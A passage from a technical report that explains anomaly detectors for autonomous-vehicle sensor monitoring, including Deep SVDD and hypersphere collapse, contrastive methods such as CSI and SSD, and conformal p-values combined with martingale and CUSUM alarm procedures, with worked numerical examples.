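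(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

It pulls every training point towards the centre, including those already close to it, which makes sense if the nominal data contain few anomalies. Training takes three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the nominal data, then keep the encoder and drop the decoder.
2. Run nominal data through the encoder once and fix c at the average output.
3. Train the encoder further on one of the two objectives. The soft-boundary version alternates between adjusting the weights for a few passes through the data and recomputing R.

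The anomaly score is s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². In the soft-boundary version, a monitor can subtract R² from this score so that a positive result means φ(x; W) lies outside the ball.

The best argument for Deep SVDD is that it trains directly on the anomaly score, minimising its average over normal data. An autoencoder instead learns to reconstruct details whether or not they help detection, and its designer has to guess how short the code should be. Ruff and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, treating each digit in turn as normal. A convolutional autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.897, while one-class Deep SVDD, which used the same encoder design and started from the autoencoder's weights, averaged 0.948. Results on small colour photographs were mixed.

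Scoring takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass through the encoder, with no decoder or repeated sampling. The monitor also stores no training images.

In a third test, closer to driving, the networks trained on 780 images of stop signs and then had to distinguish 20 signs altered by an attack algorithm from 270 ordinary ones. One-class Deep SVDD reached 0.803, the autoencoder 0.791 and the kernel method 0.675. The gap between the first two is smaller than the variation between training runs. Some of the highest anomaly scores went to ordinary signs that were badly cropped or seen from odd angles.

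### What ν bounds

If the network is fixed and R² shrinks slightly, the first term of the soft-boundary loss falls by the same amount, while each point outside the ball adds 1/(νn) times that amount to the loss. Shrinking R² therefore lowers the loss as long as fewer than νn points lie outside.

In an example with ten training points, the squared distances from the centre are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20, and ν = 0.25, so νn = 2.5.

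| R² | Points outside | Loss without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 + 11/2.5 = 13.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 + (1 + 12)/2.5 = 13.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 + (1 + 2 + 13)/2.5 = 13.4 |

The best value is R² = 8. Two points (20%) then lie outside, and three (30%) lie outside or exactly on the boundary. In general, the share of points outside is at most ν, and the share outside or on the boundary is at least ν.

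In their later review, Ruff and colleagues treat ν as an approximate false alarm rate. But the bound applies to the training points, and a deep network's weights have been adjusted to draw those points in, so new normal images may fall outside the ball more often. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) instead sets Deep SVDD's threshold on a second dataset, for a chosen false alarm probability. ν also does not limit how many anomalies land inside the ball.

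### Hypersphere collapse

The loss pulls normal inputs towards the centre, but no term in it pushes anything else away. Write the last layer of the network as

φ(x) = Vh(x) + b,

where h(x) is the output of the earlier layers, V holds the last layer's weights and b is its bias, a constant that the layer adds. Now set all weights in the network to zero and let b = c. Then φ(x) = c for every x. All distances are zero and so is the weight decay. The loss cannot be negative, so no other network does better. In the soft-boundary version the same solution has R = 0.

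In hypersphere collapse, every input scores zero, whether it shows an empty road or a fallen ladder, so the AUROC is 0.5. Checking the ν-property does not reveal the collapse, because the property still holds. No training point lies outside the ball of radius zero, and all of them lie on its boundary.

Ruff and colleagues derive three rules from this:

- **No bias terms.** Otherwise the network can learn the constant c directly.
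- **A fixed centre other than zero.** Without biases, a network of ReLU units with zero weights outputs 0 for every input. If c were 0, or if training could move it there, the collapsed solution would return.
- **No activation functions with a non-zero bound.** A sigmoid unit levels off at 1. If one of its inputs lies between 0.2 and 1 on every image, a weight of 50 brings the output to between 0.99995 and 1. The next layer can use that near-constant as a bias. A ReLU unit has no upper bound, and its lower bound of 0 is no use as a bias.

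The third rule excludes the sigmoid units that had done better than ReLU in Bouman and Heskes's small autoencoders.

These rules prevent the network from being constant on all inputs, but it can still be constant on the training data. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, (x₁, x₂), where x₂ is the brightness of a white mark on the car's bonnet and x₁ represents the rest of the scene. The mark is visible in all nominal images, so x₂ always equals 1 in them. The network φ(x) = c·x₂ has no bias and no bounded unit, yet it maps every nominal image to the centre. Because the network ignores x₁, the monitor would never raise an alarm for an obstacle on the road, although it would raise one if mud covered the mark.

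Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, write that good features need similar values for images of the same class and distinct values for images of different classes. Deep SVDD's loss measures only the first property. The ball can also fit the normal data poorly. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, mapped a thyroid dataset to two dimensions with Deep SVDD and found that a large part of the ball was empty, so an anomaly that lands there counts as normal.

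### Penalties against collapse

In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) restored the bias terms and tried two penalties.

Noise injection adds a temporary output layer trained to predict random yes-or-no labels, which are redrawn for each image at every training step. Training on these labels is supposed to keep the features of different images apart. The variance penalty is max(0, d − v), where v is the average variance of the features within a batch of images. The threshold d starts at 0.1 and is divided by ten every three passes through the data.

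The normal data were varied photographs or paintings. The anomalies were the same kinds of picture, either with coloured strokes drawn over them or cut into four blocks, with the blocks shuffled. The table gives the AUROC for the one-class objective, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Standard, no biases | Biases, no penalty | Biases and noise | Biases and variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
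| Photographs, thick strokes | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.788 | 0.808 |
| Paintings, thick strokes | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.785 |
| Photographs, shuffled | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| Paintings, shuffled | 0.690 | 0.691 | 0.697 | 0.677 |

Noise injection improved on the standard network by about 0.01 or less, except on photographs with strokes, and the variance penalty made results on these paintings worse. Restoring the biases without a penalty did little harm. Biases make collapse possible, but a pretrained network with a low learning rate does not necessarily collapse. Chong and colleagues also kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set containing anomalies, which the designer of an unsupervised monitor wouldn't have.

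At learning rates 10 and 100 times higher, every variant collapsed, including the standard network built according to the rules. Noise injection probably failed because a collapsed network can predict random labels as well as any other network can. The best prediction for a random label is 50%, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The random labels therefore perturb the features during training without penalizing collapse. The variance penalty does penalize collapse, but its threshold soon becomes tiny. With a fixed threshold, it prevented collapse even at high learning rates, but it could severely hinder feature learning.

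Avoiding collapse also did not guarantee the best features. A network that learned to recognise geometric transformations of the normal pictures scored 0.788 on shuffled photographs and 0.811 on shuffled paintings, far above all four versions of Deep SVDD. On thick strokes, however, it did worse than most of those versions.

### Keeping the decoder, or an invertible network

A hybrid keeps the decoder and adds the reconstruction error to the loss. If all inputs had the same code, the decoder could produce only one image, so collapse would cause a large error. However, the code must again hold details that matter only for reconstruction.

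*OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien, 2025) tested two hybrids on telling handwritten 3s from 8s in images with stripes, changed brightness or only the edges visible. The networks trained on 3s, some of them blurred or shifted. The two versions of Deep SVDD scored 0.51 and 0.52, barely above chance. The hybrid with a plain autoencoder also scored 0.51, and the one with a variational autoencoder scored 0.59. The reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.56.

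Their own method guides the encoder with an exact one-class SVM. Each training step fits the SVM to half of a batch of codes and penalises codes from the other half that fall outside its boundary. Training can reduce the penalty by moving those codes inward, or by moving the codes that define the boundary so that it expands to include them. The expansion counteracts collapse. This method also scored 0.59, so an 8 still looked more normal than a 3 in about four of ten pairs. As in the previous experiment, the researchers used anomalies to choose the settings.

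Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, prevent collapse through the loss itself. They use normalizing flows, which are invertible, but only those that scale volume by the same factor κ everywhere. With a suitable Gaussian around c as the target, training for maximum likelihood minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − ln κ.

The flow's loss is the Deep SVDD distance plus a penalty for shrinking volume. For example, suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the centre c is 0, and the network multiplies its input by a. Deep SVDD's loss is a², which is smallest at the collapsed solution, a = 0. The flow's loss is a² − ln a, which grows without limit as a approaches 0 and is smallest at a ≈ 0.71.

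Abu Zaid and colleagues report that such flows consistently outperform ordinary ones in industrial inspection. But the distance from the centre is now the negative log-density plus a constant, so the score shares the weaknesses of likelihood, including that out-of-distribution data can score as more normal than the training data.

### Learning the centre and radius

Deep SVDD fixes its centre before the main training begins, and an early average may be a poor choice. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, make centre and radius part of the network by expanding the square:

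‖φ(x) − c‖² − R² = ‖φ(x)‖² + wᵀφ(x) + b, with w = −2c and b = ‖c‖² − R².

An ordinary final layer computes wᵀφ(x) + b, so training can adjust the centre c and radius R along with the other weights. The length of c is fixed at 1, which excludes a centre at zero.

A trainable centre would normally risk collapse, where the network maps every input to the same point. Here labelled anomalies prevent it, because the loss penalises them for falling inside a second, larger ball, and they would incur the full penalty if the network collapsed. Yang and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the abnormal data, so the method is not unsupervised in this report's sense. On small images of clothing it averaged 0.965, against 0.903 for Deep SVDD and 0.925 for a kernel one-class SVM. That comparison cannot separate the benefit of a learned centre from that of seeing anomalies.

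### One centre for day and night

Normal driving has several modes, and a single centre fits them badly. Suppose a pretrained encoder outputs one feature, which is −2 for daytime images and 2 for night images. With equal numbers of both, the centre is 0. If the score is the squared distance from the centre, every normal image scores 4, while an anomalous image halfway between the two groups scores 0.

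Training can correct this only by moving both groups to the centre, which discards the features that distinguish day from night, such as brightness. The monitor may need brightness to detect a badly underexposed camera image at noon.

Unequal shares of day and night images cause another problem. If 90% of the images show daytime, the centre is −1.6, so day images score 0.16 and night images score 12.96. With ν = 0.15, the best ball at this stage has R² = 0.16 and excludes all night driving, because night images make up only 10% of the data and ν allows up to 15% to fall outside. Further training pulls the night images inward, but the overall false alarm rate could still be acceptable even if nearly every night image triggered an alarm.

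The review by Ruff and colleagues interprets one-class Deep SVDD as clustering with a single prototype, which suggests using several centres and scoring an input by its distance from the nearest:

s(x) = minₖ ‖φ(x) − cₖ‖².

With centres at −2 and 2, all normal images in the example score 0 and the strange one scores 4. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) builds a separate ball for each known class and penalises samples of other classes that fall inside it. This requires class labels. The time of day can provide these labels for day and night, but someone has to decide whether tunnels, snow and low sun each need their own ball. The nearest-centre rule also accepts a dark image at noon as night driving, unless the monitor uses the time of day to select the ball. If every stored normal example is a centre, no one has to choose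 the number of modes, and the score is the distance to the nearest normal example.

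## Contrastive methods: scoring by similarity to normal examples

The distance to the nearest normal example is a useful anomaly score only if similar scenes lie close together in feature space. Contrastive learning builds such a space from unlabelled normal data by training a network to match altered copies of the same input.

### The contrastive loss

The standard recipe, SimCLR, comes from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). Each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour changes and blur. An encoder turns a view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into an embedding z. The loss compares embeddings by cosine similarity,

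sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ].

The sum runs over all views except i, which are its partner j and the 2(N − 1) views of other images. The loss falls when i and j move closer together or the views of other images move away from i. A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the most similar of those other views.

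In a batch of two images with τ = 0.5, a view with similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0 to the two views of the other image has a loss of 0.31. If the 0.1 rises to 0.9, the loss rises to 0.77. A network that mapped every input to the same point would have a similarity of 1 for every pair and a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This collapse minimises Deep SVDD's loss but is a poor solution for the contrastive loss.

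The alterations determine what the network learns to ignore. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network trained with cropping alone can match them by colour and learn little about their content. Chen and colleagues combine cropping with strong colour changes to prevent this.

The repulsion can also hurt anomaly detection because it pushes normal images away from one another until they spread over the whole sphere of directions. An anomaly can then lie close to a normal image, which *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) calls an inherent problem of the method.

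### CSI: altered copies as stand-ins for anomalies

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, give the network something foreign to push away from. Their method, short for "contrasting shifted instances", creates this foreign material from the nominal images by a strong alteration called a shift, usually a rotation. Training adds three steps to SimCLR:

1. Rotate each nominal image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so that 128 originals become a batch of 512.
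2. Make two views of each and apply the SimCLR loss to all 1,024. Only two views of the same image in the same orientation are partners. The loss treats the same image in another orientation as a different image and pushes it away.
3. Train a classifier on the encoder's features to predict the rotation, and add its loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

The basic score multiplies the highest cosine similarity to any training image by the length of the new input's embedding. Tack and colleagues define it so that normal inputs score high. With the sign reversed to match the convention here, it is

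s(x) = −maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where xₘ runs over the stored training images. For example, suppose the monitor has stored the embeddings (5, 0) and (3, 4).

| New embedding | Similarity to (5, 0) | Similarity to (3, 4) | Length | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.96 | 5 | −0.96 × 5 = −4.8 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 |

The second input has the higher score and so counts as less normal, even though its embedding points in exactly the same direction as a stored example. Similarity alone would have ranked the two inputs in the opposite order. The lengths of the stored vectors have no effect because the cosine divides them out. The formula also does not limit how far the length of a query embedding can lower its score. An embedding of (100, 0) would score −100 and count as far more normal than either query.

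The full CSI score repeats this for all four rotations. It compares the rotated input with training images rotated by the same angle, and divides each result by the average length of the training embeddings at that angle. It then adds the classifier's output for the correct rotation, so an input counts as more normal when the classifier clearly recognises its orientation. Finally, it averages over random views of the input. Storing only cluster centres, 1% as many as there are training images, works almost as well as storing all the images.

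### Why familiar inputs get longer embeddings

The length of z matters even though the loss depends only on its direction. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, trace this effect to the geometry of training. Changing the length of z leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is at right angles to z, and a step in that direction can only lengthen it. For instance, moving (2, 0) sideways by 0.5 gives (2, 0.5), whose length is about 2.06. Embeddings of inputs like those that appear often in training receive many such steps, while embeddings of unfamiliar inputs receive none and stay short.

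This derivation treats each embedding as a point that training moves directly, but real training adjusts weights shared by all inputs. The pattern still appeared in trained networks. After SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, embeddings were slightly shorter for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs than for the training photographs, and much shorter for photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes. Swapping the two datasets gave the same result. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether any theoretical bound connects an embedding's length to how much the input differs from the training data.

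In their simulations, common classes also ended up with longer embeddings than rare ones. If only a tenth of the nominal recordings show night driving, night scenes may score as less normal because they are rare. Storing night examples does not fully solve this, because a new night scene can match a stored one perfectly in direction and still have a short embedding.

Tack and colleagues measured the two parts of their score separately on CIFAR-10, taking each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Similarity alone reached an AUROC of 0.901, length alone 0.927 and their product 0.933. However, Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found that length did not separate normal from anomalous images when the features came from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

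### Which shift helps

On the same one-class test, SimCLR without any shift reached 0.879 and CSI with rotation reached 0.943. Tack and colleagues tested six alterations both as an extra way to make views, which the loss pulls together, and as a shift, which the loss pushes apart. They also measured how well plain SimCLR distinguished altered images from ordinary ones.

| Alteration | Detectability under plain SimCLR | AUROC as a view | AUROC as a shift |
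|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |
| Noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Blanked patch | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Rearranged blocks | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Rotation | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |

Rotation worked best as a shift but was one of the worst views. A plausible reason is that recognising an upright horse requires features such as legs and a head, which also distinguish a horse from a truck. With rotation, pushing the shifted copies apart reached 0.916 without the classifier, the classifier alone reached 0.886, and the two together reached 0.943.

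Tack and colleagues propose choosing the alteration that plain SimCLR detects most easily, provided that the altered images remain meaningful. A designer can apply this rule without any examples of anomalies. The rule identified the two best alterations in the table but did not rank the rest correctly. A blanked patch was easier to detect than noise or blur but helped less.

The best shift also depends on the data. A rotated photograph of a texture is still an ordinary photograph of that texture. When the normal images were textures and the anomalies were textiles, rotation made CSI worse than plain SimCLR, while noise made it better. Using real photographs from other datasets in place of shifted copies also hurt performance, according to Tack and colleagues, because the loss then also trains the model to tell those photographs apart.

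### Shifts for cameras, lidar and control signals

Tack and colleagues did not test CSI on a vehicle's sensors, so the choice of shift there has to be inferred from their rule. Images from a forward-facing camera have the sky at the top and the road at the bottom, so plain SimCLR would probably detect rotated ones easily, and rotation would be the right shift under the rule. But the network may be able to identify the orientation from brightness alone, without learning anything about the objects on the road.

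For a drone camera that points straight down, treating rotated copies as negatives would do harm. The image rotates whenever the drone turns, so rotated copies are normal, and training would push apart pictures of the same ground. Rotation should instead be used to create the views that training pulls together. Tack and colleagues list aerial images among those that rotation does not shift.

Rearranging blocks would break the layout of a road scene, and blur, noise or a blanked patch would imitate a dirty or failing camera. The designer then has to remove these alterations from the views, since the loss cannot usefully pull the same pair together and push it apart. SimCLR's usual views therefore need checking. Mirroring an image moves oncoming traffic to the other side of the road, so a network that learns to ignore mirroring may also ignore a car in the wrong lane.

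The choice between views and shifts is harder for colour and brightness changes. Removing random colour changes from the views lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.879 to 0.788, but that test used only other objects as anomalies, not badly exposed images. A monitor that has to detect both might use mild colour changes as views and severe ones as shifts, or leave exposure to a separate brightness check like the one in Dario and colleagues' runway test.

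Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Rotating the cloud about its vertical axis resembles a car turning at a junction, so this rotation is at least partly normal. Tilting the cloud forward by 10° moves the road surface to a position not found in any nominal scan, much as a loose sensor mounting would. Deleting a sector of points imitates a blocked sensor.

Control signals such as speed and steering angle can't be rotated as images can. Delaying the measured turn rate by half a second relative to the steering angle is a more promising substitute than playing the recording backwards. With the delay, each signal still looks ordinary, but the physical relation between them is wrong. Reversing a speed trace of gentle braking makes it look like gentle acceleration, which is normal.

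### Contrastive detectors for sensor time series

Time-series methods construct their pairs in several ways, some of which *PaAno+* (2026) reviews. One method, CARLA (unrelated to the driving simulator), injects artificial anomalies into normal recordings to create negative examples. Another finds matching pairs by dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two signals in time to align them. A third trains the embeddings of a signal and its frequency spectrum to be similar. CARLA is the closest to CSI, and it too depends on the designer's guess about what an anomalous signal looks like.

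With many signals, the designer also has to decide which changes the network should ignore. *CALAD* (2026) makes this decision for each channel (a sensor or variable). Without anomaly labels, it uses reconstruction errors to estimate which channels matter for detecting anomalies, then trains the network to ignore variations in the others and stay sensitive to disruptions in the relevant ones. However, an autoencoder can reconstruct some anomalies almost perfectly, which could lead the method to mistake an important channel for an irrelevant one.

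The relations between channels can also change during normal operation. A loaded vehicle brakes differently from an empty one, and a wet road changes how speed responds to brake pressure. In *Contrast to Detect*, Pei, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that contrastive methods which force different views of such a system to agree wrongly assume that these relations stay fixed. Their method represents the relations as a series of sparse graphs and contrasts a stable reference with the two graphs that differ most, so that the model learns from the change. In their experiments, the contrastive term worked best as a mild addition to the training loss, and strict agreement did worse.

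### A mean and covariance instead of stored examples

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, replace the nearest example with a summary of all of them. They train with SimCLR, scale every feature vector to length 1, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training features. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is here the scaled feature vector. This divides the deviation in each direction by the usual variance in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances 0.09 and 0.0025. The point (0.3, 0) has a squared ordinary distance of 0.09 from the mean, and (0, 0.2) has only 0.04. Their Mahalanobis scores are 1 and 16, because 0.2 is a very unusual value for the second feature.

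Without the scaling, the directions in which normal features vary most would dominate the distance, and these directions were the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) adds that high-variance directions in contrastive features can help or hurt, depending on the score.

If normal data form separate day and night groups, a single mean can fall between them, and an anomaly at that point would score 0. Sehwag and colleagues tried using several clusters, each with its own mean and covariance, but one cluster worked best for the last block of the network, even with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal data. Driving data may behave differently. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) notes that feature clusters may not be Gaussian, and describes an alternative that doesn't assume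 they are, the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

When only one class was normal, Sehwag and colleagues added a penalty, similar to Deep SVDD's loss, that pulls features towards their batch mean. This version reached 0.900 on one-class CIFAR-10, below CSI.

*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) fits a separate Gaussian to each class and scores an input by the class under which it is most probable. The method needs class labels for the normal data, both to fit the Gaussians and to compute a classification loss that is added after contrastive training. But the paper's argument for contrastive training also applies without labels. A classifier keeps only the features that separate its classes, so it may discard the one that would reveal an anomaly. A contrastive network retains more features because it has to tell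 individual images apart.

Adding contrastive training raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.783 when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the anomalous data. The worst remaining errors were on classes similar to the known ones. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, which includes cars and trucks, accepted many pickup trucks and buses as normal.

### Adapting features from another dataset

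A designer can adapt a network pretrained on a large general dataset to the normal data instead of training one from scratch. Reiss and Hoshen found that the ordinary contrastive loss quickly ruins the pretrained features. A pretrained network places similar normal images in one small region of the sphere. The loss mainly spreads them apart, which destroys the compactness that made anomalies stand out.

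The mean-shifted loss measures angles from the centre of the normal features instead of from the origin. For example, two normal embeddings of length 1 might point 10° above and 10° below the horizontal axis. Measured from the origin, they are 20° apart and have a similarity of 0.94, so the ordinary loss pushes hard to separate them. Measured from their centre at (0.985, 0), they point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. They already count as well separated, so training can focus on bringing altered views of the same image together.

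The anomaly score is the sum of 1 − sim over the nearest training examples; Reiss and Hoshen use two. On one-class CIFAR-10, this reached 0.972, compared with 0.958 for the same pretrained features without adaptation, so most of the performance came from pretraining. The loss gave no advantage over ordinary contrastive losses in a network trained from scratch. Even with pretrained features, it eventually leads to collapse, so training has to stop early.

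The method depends less on the normal data forming a single compact group. With nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, it reached 0.853, compared with 0.804 for the unadapted features and 0.790 for CSI. Anomalies that differ only slightly from normal data are harder to detect. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* reports this problem in ear examinations, where the embeddings of normal and abnormal images stayed close together even after mean-shifted training.

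For features used without adaptation, the choice of pretraining data may matter more than the size of the network. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) attributes the advantage of the best embedding model in its tests mainly to that model's broad training data, rather than to its size or embedding dimension alone. With ImageNet features, Reiss and Hoshen obtained good results on aerial photographs (0.977) but a lower score on close-up images of manufacturing defects (0.872), which are often subtle.

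## Turning scores into alarms with a known false alarm rate

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that only 1% of normal frames score above it. At 20 frames a second, the monitor then raises

0.01 × 20 × 3,600 = 720

false alarms an hour. The flagged frames tend to come in bursts, but their average number is still 720. Flagging one normal frame an hour would require a false alarm rate of 1 in 72,000 frames. Such a high threshold would miss an anomaly that raises the score only moderately, even if it did so for several seconds. A better approach first converts each score into a probability with a known meaning, then combines the evidence from many frames.

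### The conformal p-value

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of a calibration set, nominal data held out of training, and let s be the score of a new input. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few calibration inputs scored as high as the new one. If four of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score s, then p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.

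The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose the new input is normal, its score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, and no two scores are equal.
2. The new score is then equally likely to be the highest, the second highest and so on, down to the lowest of the n + 1 scores.
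3. If it is the k-th highest, p = k/(n + 1). The probability that p ≤ k/(n + 1) is therefore exactly k/(n + 1).

Therefore, P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for any α between 0 and 1. Ties only make p larger, so the bound still holds. A monitor that raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.01 has a false alarm rate of at most 1% per frame, for any scoring network and any data distribution.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. Without it, a score above all 99 calibration scores would have a p-value of zero, implying that normal inputs never score that high, even though one in 100 does.

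### What the guarantee covers

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the bound holds on average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and the false alarm rate it gives may exceed the bound. With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, the true false alarm rate averages 5% across possible sets, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the draw of the calibration set. The adjustment can make anomalies harder to detect.

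The derivation doesn't involve anomalies. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) attributes the guarantee to the calibration procedure, not to the detector. A random number generator used as an anomaly score would satisfy the bound and flag 1% of anomalies. A collapsed one-class network would also satisfy it, because it would give every input the same score, so every p-value would be 1 and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

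The false alarm rate α is the fraction of normal frames that trigger an alarm, not the probability that a given alarm is false. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is anomalous and a monitor with α = 1% catches every anomaly. Over 100,000 frames, it raises 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

### Betting against normality

A single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence of an anomaly, but ten in a row are strong evidence. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to accumulate such evidence as a betting game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and, before seeing each p-value p, chooses a betting function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. The capital is then multiplied by f(p). If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they should be for normal data, the capital is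 a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

The power martingale bets on small p-values with f(p) = εp^(ε−1), for some ε between 0 and 1. After N frames the capital is

M = Πᵢ εpᵢ^(ε−1).

With ε = 0.5, f(p) = 0.5/√p, so a p-value below 0.25 increases the capital and a larger one reduces it.

| Frame | p-value | Factor 0.5/√p | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
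| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 10 | 78.1 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5 | 391 |

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital in a fair game ever reaches C is at most 1/C. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 100 would raise an alarm at frame 6. On normal data, its probability of raising an alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

The best ε depends on how small the p-values become during an anomaly, which nobody knows in advance. The simple mixture martingale averages the power martingale over all ε from 0 to 1, and an average of martingales is also a martingale. It reaches about 322 for the sequence in the table, so averaging over ε instead of choosing one loses little here.

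Fedorova and colleagues tried the mixture on 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal codes. After random shuffling, which makes the data exchangeable, the capital ended at about 0.01. In the original order, with the training images before the test images, it reached 2 × 10¹⁰, which is strong evidence that the data were not exchangeable, even though the collection looks uniform to its users.

### Recovering lost capital with CUSUM

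Betting against normality steadily loses capital while the data are normal. With ε = 0.5, the natural logarithm of the capital falls by 0.19 per frame on average, so after one minute at 20 frames a second the capital is typically near 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If an anomaly then produces p-values of 0.01, each multiplies the capital by 5, and the capital takes about 147 frames, or more than seven seconds, to reach 100. A newly started martingale would need three frames. The mixture loses capital much more slowly because it includes cautious bets with ε near 1, but *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses other procedures because of the time needed to recover lost capital.

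One of these is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold c, and then restarts. Classical CUSUM requires the distributions before and after the change to be known, but the conformal version requires only that normal observations be independent and identically distributed. For such data, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) show in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* that the average time between false alarms is at least c observations. At 20 frames a second, c = 72,000 therefore gives at most one false alarm an hour on average. With ε = 0.5, seven successive p-values of 0.01 would reach that threshold, since each multiplies the capital by 5 and 5⁷ = 78,125.

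CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, whereas Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a monitor cannot have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a probability below 1 of ever raising one. For a vehicle that drives for years, limiting the frequency of false alarms is the more practical goal. A long average time alone would still allow many runs to raise a false alarm in the first few seconds, if the other runs lasted long enough to compensate. Their procedures therefore also limit early alarms. With an average time to a false alarm of at least 72,000 frames, the probability of a false alarm in the first minute (1,200 frames) is at most 1,200/72,000, or about 1.7%.

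They also prove that the older conformal procedures can be slow to detect a change. The delay of a plain martingale can grow in proportion to the length of normal operation before the change. The delay of conformal CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can grow with the square root of the guaranteed average time between false alarms. Their method starts a new mixture martingale at every frame and combines them, which makes both kinds of growth logarithmic. In one simulation, where the mean shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, it detected the latest-occurring change about 350 times faster than a plain martingale. The theory assumes independent observations, but video frames are not independent.

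#### A fixed or a growing comparison set

The theorem that the p-values are independent and uniform applies when each new input is added to the comparison set for later inputs and ties are broken at random. Adding the inputs has a drawback that Vovk and colleagues call decay. After a change, the new observations gradually become normal relative to this set, and the capital stops growing. An anomaly that does not trigger the alarm soon may therefore never trigger it.

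A fixed calibration set prevents decay, but the p-values computed from it are dependent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues show how this effect accumulates in Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three times as many new inputs as calibration scores, a test designed for a 5% error rate has an error rate of 20.5% in large samples. With a calibration set of 2,040 images, a camera at 20 frames a second would reach that ratio in about five minutes. If an unlucky calibration set makes −ln p average more than 1 on normal frames, the capital of the mixture martingale also eventually grows without limit on those frames.

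### The detectors for the simulated brake

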